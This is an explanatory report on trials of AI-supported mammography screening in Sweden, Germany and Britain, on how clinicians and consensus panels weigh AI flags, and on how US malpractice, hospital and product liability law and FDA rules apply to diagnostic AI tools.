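A screening programme takes mammograms of women without symptoms and recalls women for further tests, such as ultrasound, if their images look suspicious. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, according to Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist quoted in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, so most recalls are false alarms.

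### Ordinary double reading

European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Britain, disagreements between the two readers go to arbitration.

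*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* gives figures from 122,969 examinations read this way. Of every 1,000 examinations, 88 went to a consensus discussion, 32 led to a recall and about 6 led to a cancer diagnosis. Another 1.7 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round.

Double reading finds more cancers than a single reader. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5% and second readers 67.8%, while the whole process reached 74.0%. Specificity stayed at about 98% because arbitrators cleared roughly half of the healthy women whose cases reached them. They also cleared about 9% of the women with cancer, so arbitration misses some cancers even without AI.

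### MASAI: one reader or two

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

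*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, every 1,000 mammograms needed about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so about 880 had one reader and 120 had two.

Detecting more cancers doesn't show that the AI group missed fewer dangerous ones. To check this, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers among the trial's 105,934 randomly assigned women, excluding 19, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

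| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial narrowly met its target. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) lists a reduced interval cancer rate as a finding, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

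The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Radiologists might have found them at that round, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Some might instead have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm and the women were treated unnecessarily.

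The position paper argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms can look the same. A fall in cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence of a benefit.

The effect of the threshold also depends on the software version. In a comparison of versions, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 with the version used in MASAI, so 12.9% would have had only one reader. With a newer version, 6.5% would have had only one. Updating the software therefore changes which women get a second reader, even if the rule stays the same.

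### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use software from Vara, a company where some of the researchers worked. At least one of the two radiologists used the software in 260,739 cases.

The software labelled about 59% of these mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. It rated another 1.5% highly suspicious but did not show this rating at first. If the radiologist called one of those mammograms normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

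| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Software rates the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist calls it normal and sees the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepts the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalls the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnose cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group. The other radiologist read each mammogram independently and could have flagged some of the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that screening would otherwise have missed them.

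Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine this after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the 52% rejection rate could reflect good judgement, under-reliance on the AI or both.

Radiologists also overrode the "normal" label, sending 8,032 mammograms with that label to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But 20 women's cancers would have gone undetected in that round, and a programme has to decide whether avoiding 1,905 recalls justifies missing them.

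The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
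| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read a mammogram and whether the software had labelled it normal. It more than doubles the estimated gain in detection and changes the estimated effect on recall from an increase to a slight decrease. Other statistical methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction.

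Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) accounted for 0.6 of the adjusted gain of 1.0 cancers per 1,000. Some of these cases would never have become invasive, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI, where sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ.

### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI program made by Lunit each read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram went to a consensus discussion if either radiologist flagged it or the AI's score exceeded a threshold.

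This design let the researchers compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI on the same women. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did.

Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute led a later analysis of what the panels did with each kind of flag. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of these two figures.

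| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels recalled women flagged only by AI about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Panels also seem to have given little weight to the AI's failure to flag a mammogram. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel usually recalled the woman, but only 1 in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

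Dembrower's team thinks panels relied less on AI than on a fellow radiologist, and may therefore have recalled too few of the women AI flagged. If panels had recalled women flagged only by AI as often as those flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled another 96 per 1,000 women discussed. If 3.4% of these 96 had cancer, the panels would have found about three more cancers.

This is only an illustration, because a high cancer rate among recalled women does not prove that the panel was too strict. The AI might flag a few obvious cancers that both radiologists had overlooked, along with many harmless spots that anyone would dismiss on a second look. A panel that recalled only the obvious cases would then produce the same figures without missing any cancers. Whether the panel was too strict depends on how many of the women it almost recalled had cancer. Dembrower's team acknowledges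 that signs flagged only by AI may be less obvious to radiologists, and planned to count interval cancers among the women whom the panels did not recall.

### Who may dismiss the tool's flag

The three studies give different people the power to dismiss a warning from the tool.

| | What the warning triggers | Who can dismiss it | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A second radiologist also reads the mammogram | The two radiologists, if both see nothing suspicious | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (interim result) |
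| PRAIM | An alert after a normal reading | The radiologist who sees it | 3.7% with AI, 3.8% without (adjusted) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | A consensus discussion | The panel | 4% lower with AI replacing one radiologist |

In PRAIM, one radiologist could dismiss an alert in seconds, and the mammogram got no further review unless the other radiologist had flagged it. The programme could instead have sent every rejected alert to the consensus conference, which would have added at most 1,156 discussions to the 32,341 held in the AI group, an increase of less than 4%. This seems worth trying, given how many of the accepted alerts led to cancer diagnoses.

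A mandatory discussion helps only if the panel takes the AI's flag seriously. The panel could discuss each mammogram without knowing whether AI or a radiologist had flagged it, but this would withhold useful information, because the two kinds of flag imply different chances of cancer. It would probably be better to show the panel how often each kind of flag has turned out to be cancer, including flags the panel dismissed. A programme could test both approaches by randomly assigning cases to them.

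The panels' caution also helps explain why recalls fell in ScreenTrustCAD. Panels recalled 14.2% of the cases that only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those that only the AI had flagged. Replacing a radiologist with AI gives panels fewer of the first kind of case and more of the second. If panels came to trust the AI more, the recall rate would probably rise, along with the number of cancers found. A programme should therefore not expect to find all the cancers that panels may now be dismissing while keeping the lower recall rate.

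Sánchez reports interim results for the first 80,033 women in MASAI. With AI, the trial recalled about 2 more women and detected 1 more cancer per 1,000 women screened, while the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Recalls rose more in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, from 5.4% to 6.1%, while detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000. Both studies had about two extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, which compares well with ordinary screening, where programmes recall several healthy women for every cancer they find.

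Using AI as a reader can also create more work for consensus panels. In *Possible strategies*, replacing one radiologist with AI on past examinations would have increased the share sent to consensus discussion from 8.8% to 10.4%. For every 100,000 women screened, this would save 100,000 individual readings but add 1,600 discussions, each involving several people.

### EDITH and changes to existing programmes

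Britain is now testing two of these rules against ordinary double reading in the EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) trial. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a planned start in April 2025, with five AI systems. But recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and NHS England now says there are four systems. Cambridge is the first of 30 sites.

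The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women. Researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements:

- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, then AI replaces the second reader. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration.
- AI scores it first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and both can see the AI's result. Disagreements go to arbitration, and so does every mammogram with a very high score.

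The rule for very high scores prevents one or two readers from dismissing the AI's strongest warnings without arbitration. Human arbitrators still make the final decision, so they too could under-rely on the AI. EDITH will measure how often cases go to arbitration. Publishing how often arbitrators recall women whom only the AI flagged, as Dembrower's team did, would also help.

The EDITH researchers would consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 acceptable. With about 2.1 million NHS screenings a year, that would mean 2,100 more cancers detected and up to 4,200 more recalls annually. Enrolment runs until November 2028, and the first analysis will come before the researchers can count interval cancers, which the latest MASAI paper examined. EDITH will therefore have no results on interval cancers for several years.

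Some screening providers have started using AI without waiting for such trials. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a live rollout in Hungary in which two radiologists read as usual and AI could send further cases to arbitration. They report 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Kheiron, which made the AI, employed some of the researchers. This arrangement can find cancers that both radiologists missed, but it does not relieve a shortage of radiologists because it still needs two readers.

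Programmes appear to have been slower to remove human readers. Vara's recent European certification allows programmes to leave normal examinations to its software but doesn't require them to. Germany's binding national guideline required double reading during PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues wanted guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading, once the risks and legal implications had been assessed.

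Any programme that changes its disagreement rule will also have to test the AI's threshold locally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's AI at 12 NHS sites that did not affect patients' care. The AI's scores on new mammograms differed enough from its scores on earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold. If the AI had been acting as a reader, the old threshold would have sent the wrong number of cases to arbitration.

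### Programmes with a single reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, as the Dutch researcher Sarah Verboom told AJMC. MASAI saved work by dropping the second reader for most women, so most American clinics couldn't save work the same way. They might gain more in detection than European clinics, because they would be adding AI to a single reading, whereas European clinics already have two. But none of these studies compared one radiologist using AI with one working without it.

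American radiologists also recall more women. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports a comparison in which radiologists recalled 7.2% of women after digital mammography, more than three times the rate in MASAI. In *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Hall (2025) describes the comparison as retrospective. AI alone would have recalled 14% of women at one threshold and 41.8% at a lower one. At the higher threshold, it would also have found fewer cancers than the radiologists (74.4% sensitivity versus 88.6%).

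A European panel can handle many false alarms from AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, panels dismissed more than 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. A radiologist working alone would have to dismiss those mammograms herself or recall far more women.

PRAIM's alert is probably the easiest of the three rules to adapt, because it needs only one radiologist and appears after she has given an opinion. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted alerts for 1,077 women, but the consensus conference and the other steps before recall ruled out half of them. If the programme had recalled them all, at least 204 (19%) would have had cancer. That is higher than the 15% for all recalls in the AI group, so the alert might work well without a panel. However, this assumes that American radiologists would accept and reject alerts much as the German ones did. A German radiologist who rejected an alert knew that a colleague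 would also read the mammogram, whereas an American radiologist would usually be the last person to see it before the clinic told the woman her result was normal.

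## How United States law treats a decision shared with a tool

If an American radiologist dismisses an AI alert on a mammogram and the woman turns out to have cancer, she may sue the radiologist, the clinic and the company that made the software. Her claim would depend mainly on state law, which judges developed for doctors working without AI. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), no federal statute divides responsibility between clinicians and AI systems, and malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI.

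### What the patient has to prove

Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists four elements of a malpractice claim: duty, breach, injury and causation. The patient must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this breach injured her.

Suppose the radiologist reading the head scan of the man on blood thinners dismisses the patch the tool flagged as calcium, but it is a fresh bleed that leaves the man with brain damage. Nobody is likely to dispute that the radiologist owed him a duty of care or that he was injured, so the case would depend on whether the radiologist breached that duty and whether the breach caused the injury.

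A wrong diagnosis is not a breach if a reasonable radiologist could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The jury decides this, usually after hearing an expert from each side. Most states compare the doctor with colleagues nationwide, though some give weight to local practice.

Courts traditionally based the standard of care on custom, meaning what doctors in the specialty normally do. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe a shift towards asking what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. Mello explains that the 2024 Restatement of medical malpractice law, an influential summary that is not binding until a court adopts it, likewise requires the care that similar providers regard as competent, and that customary practice may fall short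 of this. A radiologist who never read the tool's label could defend herself under the older test by showing that none of her colleagues did either, but under the newer test a jury could find that they were all careless.

The man must also show that a correct report would have spared him the damage. If treatment works in only 40% of patients like him, he would probably lose in a state that requires him to prove that the error more likely than not caused the damage. Some states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

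Causation becomes harder to prove if a patient's complaint is about the hospital's use of the tool. In fields where clinicians do better with AI than alone, Mello asks what would have happened without it. A patient whose bleed the tool did not flag might have had the same result if the radiologist had worked without it.

### The combinations of advice and decision

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) wrote the best-known analysis of how these rules apply to AI, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the AI's advice matches usual care, whether it is right, and whether the physician follows it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that physicians currently face liability only when they depart from the standard of care and injure the patient as a result.

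In their treatment example, a hospital's AI tool recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) later tested a version of this example on the public in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, with a usual dose of 900 mg every three weeks and an unusual dose of 4,500 mg.

In four of the eight combinations, the physician gives the right dose, so the woman suffers no injury and has no claim. The table shows the other four, in which she is harmed. Its last column is an inference from what Price and colleagues expected to happen as AI use spreads.

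| Tool's advice | Physician's decision | If usual care is the test | If following the tool becomes usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, right | Overrides it and gives the unusual dose | Liable | Liable |
| Usual dose, wrong | Follows it | Not liable | Not liable |
| Unusual dose, right | Overrides it and gives the usual dose | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| Unusual dose, wrong | Follows it | Liable | Probably not liable |

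Under today's test, a physician who gives the usual dose is not liable, and one who gives the unusual dose is liable if it harms the patient, whatever the tool recommended. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that, legally, the "safest" use of AI is to confirm decisions the physician would have made anyway. Gerke repeated this conclusion in October 2025, according to Medical Economics (2025).

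Price and colleagues recognised that following that advice would waste much of a good tool's value. In the earlier example of 100 difficult head scans, a radiologist who used the tool only to confirm her own readings would still get 85 right, whereas she would get 97 right if she always chose correctly between her reading and the tool's.

Juries may not strictly apply the legal rule described in the table. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people consider both whether the care was usual and whether the physician followed the tool.

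### Why diagnosis fits the table less well

In diagnosis, usual care mostly concerns how the clinician works, because a diagnosis of "bleed" or "no bleed" can't be usual or unusual in the way a dose can. A radiologist looks through all the images, compares them with earlier scans, considers the patient's history and reports what she finds. Whether she was negligent depends on how she reached her answer as well as on the answer itself.

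This gives the tool's advice more legal weight than it has in the chemotherapy example. The flag is part of the circumstances in which the radiologist acted, even if few other hospitals use such a program. Sánchez writes that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

Suppose two radiologists reject the same correct flag from an AI tool. One measures the density of the patch, finds a similar patch on an old scan, and warns the emergency physician that some doubt remains. The other dismisses the flag within seconds. The first has a much better legal defence, although both misdiagnosed the patient.

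Following wrong advice also gives less protection than the table implies. In the chemotherapy example, a physician who follows wrong advice is safe if the advice matches usual care. A missing flag is different, because triage software only orders the queue and usual care is to read the whole scan. A radiologist who skimmed an unflagged scan and missed a bleed would be unlikely to escape liability by saying the tool had found nothing. The patient's lawyer might use that explanation as evidence that the radiologist had not looked properly.

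False flags can lead to claims too. If the radiologist reports harmless calcium as a bleed and the emergency physician reverses the man's blood thinner, the man could have a stroke. The jury would then have to decide whether a competent radiologist would have recognised the calcium despite the flag.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) points out that AI tools perform differently in different groups, which makes it difficult in all these cases for a patient to prove that the physician should have known the output was unreliable for that patient.

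A label based on local testing would partly remove this obstacle. If it warned that the program often misses thin subdural bleeds, a patient with such a bleed could argue that the radiologist had reason to look for one. It would be a poor strategy for hospitals to avoid measuring their tools' errors, even though they might think it safer, because the warning helps prevent the injury and a patient could argue that failing to test the tool was careless.

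### If using a tool becomes usual care

MedTech Dive reported in 2019 that Price and colleagues expected AI to become part of the standard of care eventually. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, they wrote that relying on AI to depart from usual care would probably become a defence well before courts held physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

In the chemotherapy example, the law would first protect a physician who followed the tool's wrong advice to give 4,500 mg. Later, a physician who gave 900 mg when the tool had correctly recommended more could be liable. Between the two changes, physicians could follow or reject unusual advice with relatively little legal risk.

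The first change does not seem to have happened yet for diagnosis. Sánchez (2026) concludes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. The AMA's early 2026 survey supports this, since only 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis. Another Medical Economics (2025) article describes focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union, who generally did not regard AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

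This will probably change at different times for different tools and specialties. A brain-bleed program could become usual care in large stroke centres years before a language model does in family medicine. Under the newer legal test, the standard of care also might not depend on how many clinicians use a tool. A court might find that competent radiologists regard a tool as necessary even though most hospitals still lack it, or that a popular tool, such as Epic's first sepsis model, is inadequate.

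Even then, the standard would more likely require clinicians to consult the tool than to obey it. A radiologist who checked the flagged patch and rejected the flag for a good reason would have used the tool as her competent colleagues do. The third row of the table is therefore marked only "possibly liable".

### Claims against hospitals

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees at work, so a patient who can prove a case against an employed radiologist can usually recover from the hospital too. Many American radiologists work for independent groups, and the hospital may then avoid this kind of liability. In many states, however, it can still be liable if it led the patient to believe that the radiologist was its employee.

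A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness, which lawyers call corporate negligence. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* lists corporate negligence, malpractice and product liability among the claims that AI could prompt. According to Medical Economics, a hospital's duties cover validation, training, consent procedures and auditing.

Several failures described earlier could support such a claim. A hospital might buy a tool without checking it on its own scanners, use on children a program approved for adults, or fail to tell radiologists about a known weakness. It might also fail to notice that the share of flagged patients has tripled after an update.

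Mello describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a sepsis tool to check 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alert the nurse if the estimated risk reaches 25%. Previously, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler, less accurate calculator. The tool issues no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of other illnesses and recent surgery. By the time his nurse notices that he is getting worse, he has severe sepsis, and he dies.

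A claim against the nurse would depend on whether a reasonable nurse would have watched Mr Park more closely. The claim against the hospital may be stronger. Mello asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the tool only in addition to the old screening, and what it had told them about the tool's performance. If the hospital replaced the old screening without warning nurses about patients like Mr Park, it arguably encouraged them to take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

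His family would still have to prove causation. The old calculator was less accurate than the tool and might also have missed him, but a nurse who examined him at the start of the shift might have caught the problem.

The decided cases mostly involve simpler failures. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update a surgical microscope's software. The patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software performed administrative functions. This can help a patient, since many states require more for malpractice claims, such as a supporting statement from a medical expert. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly. The defendants were physicians, a technician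 and a clinic.

Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals supervise each tool according to its risk, based on how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. By this reasoning, software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist needs closer monitoring than an equally accurate program whose output a radiologist checks, because nobody else can catch its mistakes before they reach the patient.

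### Claims against developers

A patient can bring a product liability claim over a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries to see how courts decide such claims when the product is software. Some of these decisions were unrelated to health care, and few involved AI. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering program could affect a later case about a machine-learning tool.

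Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Product liability law traditionally concerns tangible objects, and Mello and Guha found judges reluctant to extend it to software. In one case outside medicine, the court dismissed design claims because it did not consider algorithms to be products and because such claims could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a drug-management program's interface was defective because it led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

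A ruling outside medicine has since favoured people suing developers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so it settles little for diagnostic software.

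Even where software counts as a product, patients struggle to prove a design defect. Most states require them to identify a reasonable, safer alternative design and show that the injury was foreseeable. Mello and Guha found that showing an error in the output was not enough, because courts wanted to know how and why it occurred. Patients can't easily establish this for a machine-learning model whose workings even experts can't fully explain.

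If a program missed a patient's bleed, the patient could propose a lower alert threshold as the safer design. The developer would reply that a lower threshold causes more false alarms, which also harm patients. The jury would then have to choose between two designs that both make errors. The patient would also need to show that the lower threshold would have caught this bleed, perhaps by obtaining the score the program gave it.

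A developer sued for failure to warn can rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, which *AI in Radiology* applies to AI devices. Under this doctrine, the maker fulfils its duty by warning the physician, who then has to weigh the risks for the patient. The doctrine covers only warnings, so it does not excuse a badly designed product, and it protects the maker only if the warning was adequate. A developer that knew its program missed thin subdural bleeds but published only an overall sensitivity would have a weak defence.

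The doctrine fits some AI tools poorly because it assumes that a physician stands between the product and the patient and can judge the risk. A triage program may delay a scan in the queue before any physician has seen it, and when software reports normal exams on its own, there is no physician to warn about the individual case.

Federal law also blocks some state claims about medical devices, an effect called pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied pre-emption to a device that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI tools instead took the substantial-equivalence route. The Court had allowed claims about a device that took that route in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), so pre-emption will often not protect the makers of AI tools. Mello and Guha write that pre-emption protects certain devices that the FDA has "cleared", which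 could mislead because "cleared" normally refers to devices that took the substantial-equivalence route.

The law is less certain for devices authorized through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a federal trial court in Louisiana held that federal law pre-empted claims about a glucose monitor authorized this way. If other courts agree, makers of some first-of-their-kind AI tools could gain the same protection.

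### Sampson v. HeartWise

The most discussed American case on screening software, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, came from a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. The Alabama Supreme Court decided it on 26 May 2023, and Justia hosts the opinion.

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic owned by two family doctors. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from the company HeartWise.

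Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise's employees entered them into its software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to fixed protocols. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. One of the clinic's doctors read Sampson's heart tracing himself and judged it normal, though a cardiologist later called by the family thought it too poor to interpret. The clinic's doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images of Sampson's heart before he died. HeartWise seems to have received only the measurements taken from the images.

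The report put the ultrasound measurements in the normal range. In September a nurse practitioner reviewed it with Sampson and, according to his mother, essentially told him that he was healthy. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. The autopsy showed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

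| Claim | Supreme Court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | No evidence that its brochure and sign changed what he did |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | Several reasons, including the contract |

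The contract gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded from this and other terms that HeartWise had promised to provide the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and deciding whether to refer Sampson to a cardiologist.

But the court did not hold that such a clause protects a developer from every negligence claim. It accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated accurate data entry and accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. Sampson's widow had not alleged that HeartWise failed at either, and she had no evidence that it did. She also had not alleged that the program was negligently designed.

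Her own experts weakened this part of her case. The cardiologist said that HeartWise had built the program for people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. The court added that her complaints concerned medical care. Alabama handles such complaints under a malpractice statute, which both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise. A patient in Alabama who sues a software company may therefore do better to allege a specific fault in the software than a failure to diagnose.

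Summaries of the case often simplify it. The negligence claim against the developer was dismissed for several reasons, but the court revived the fraud claim. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) says the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, which was only one of those reasons, and omits the fraud claim. The court also revived the claim against the physicians on a procedural point, over the chief justice's dissent, without considering whether they had been careless. Mello and Guha instead write that this claim could proceed because the physicians allegedly should have scrutinised the software's recommendation.

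The decision is weak guidance on how far doctors may rely on AI, because it binds only Alabama's courts, the program applied fixed protocols, and the court found nobody negligent. The court also did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or had caused the death, because the defendants had not raised those points in time. The facts still illustrate the danger of using a tool on patients it was not built for, and any hospital can check for that.

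### No verdict squarely on point

No American court seems to have published a verdict on whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding a machine-learning diagnostic tool. In November 2026, Bettelheim's example of a lawsuit over an algorithm-driven medical decision was Sampson, which was then more than three years old. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

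AI tools may have harmed patients despite the lack of verdicts. Mello notes that few negligent injuries lead to a claim, and Tobia and colleagues point out that many malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. A patient may also never learn that software was involved, because triage programs often leave no trace in the report.

Experts differ on who will bear liability. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies will probably get better at protecting themselves, leaving doctors and hospitals to pay. Both could be right, since Hilbert was describing court rulings and Sheppard's prediction is partly about contracts. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws protecting physicians who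 use AI tools as intended.

### Federal rules on decision support

Lawyers on either side of a malpractice case can use federal rules as evidence of what a reasonable clinician or hospital does, but those rules do not set the standard of care.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which programs the agency does not regulate as devices. Under a 2016 statute, a program has to meet four conditions:

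- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out every program that reads scans, even if it explains its results well. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes could qualify. The previous guidance, from 2022, generally required a program to offer a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

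The fourth condition could matter in court. If a program escaped FDA review on the ground that doctors can check its reasoning, its developer has a good argument that the doctor should have checked it. The patient's lawyer could make the same argument against the doctor. The doctor could answer that they were able to review the basis for the recommendation but didn't have time. They could also answer that the program gave persuasive reasons but left out the decisive fact, so reviewing those reasons would not have revealed the mistake.

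These rules may change again. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Its decision will not cover all the AI used in hospitals, because the agency oversees only software that meets the definition of a device.

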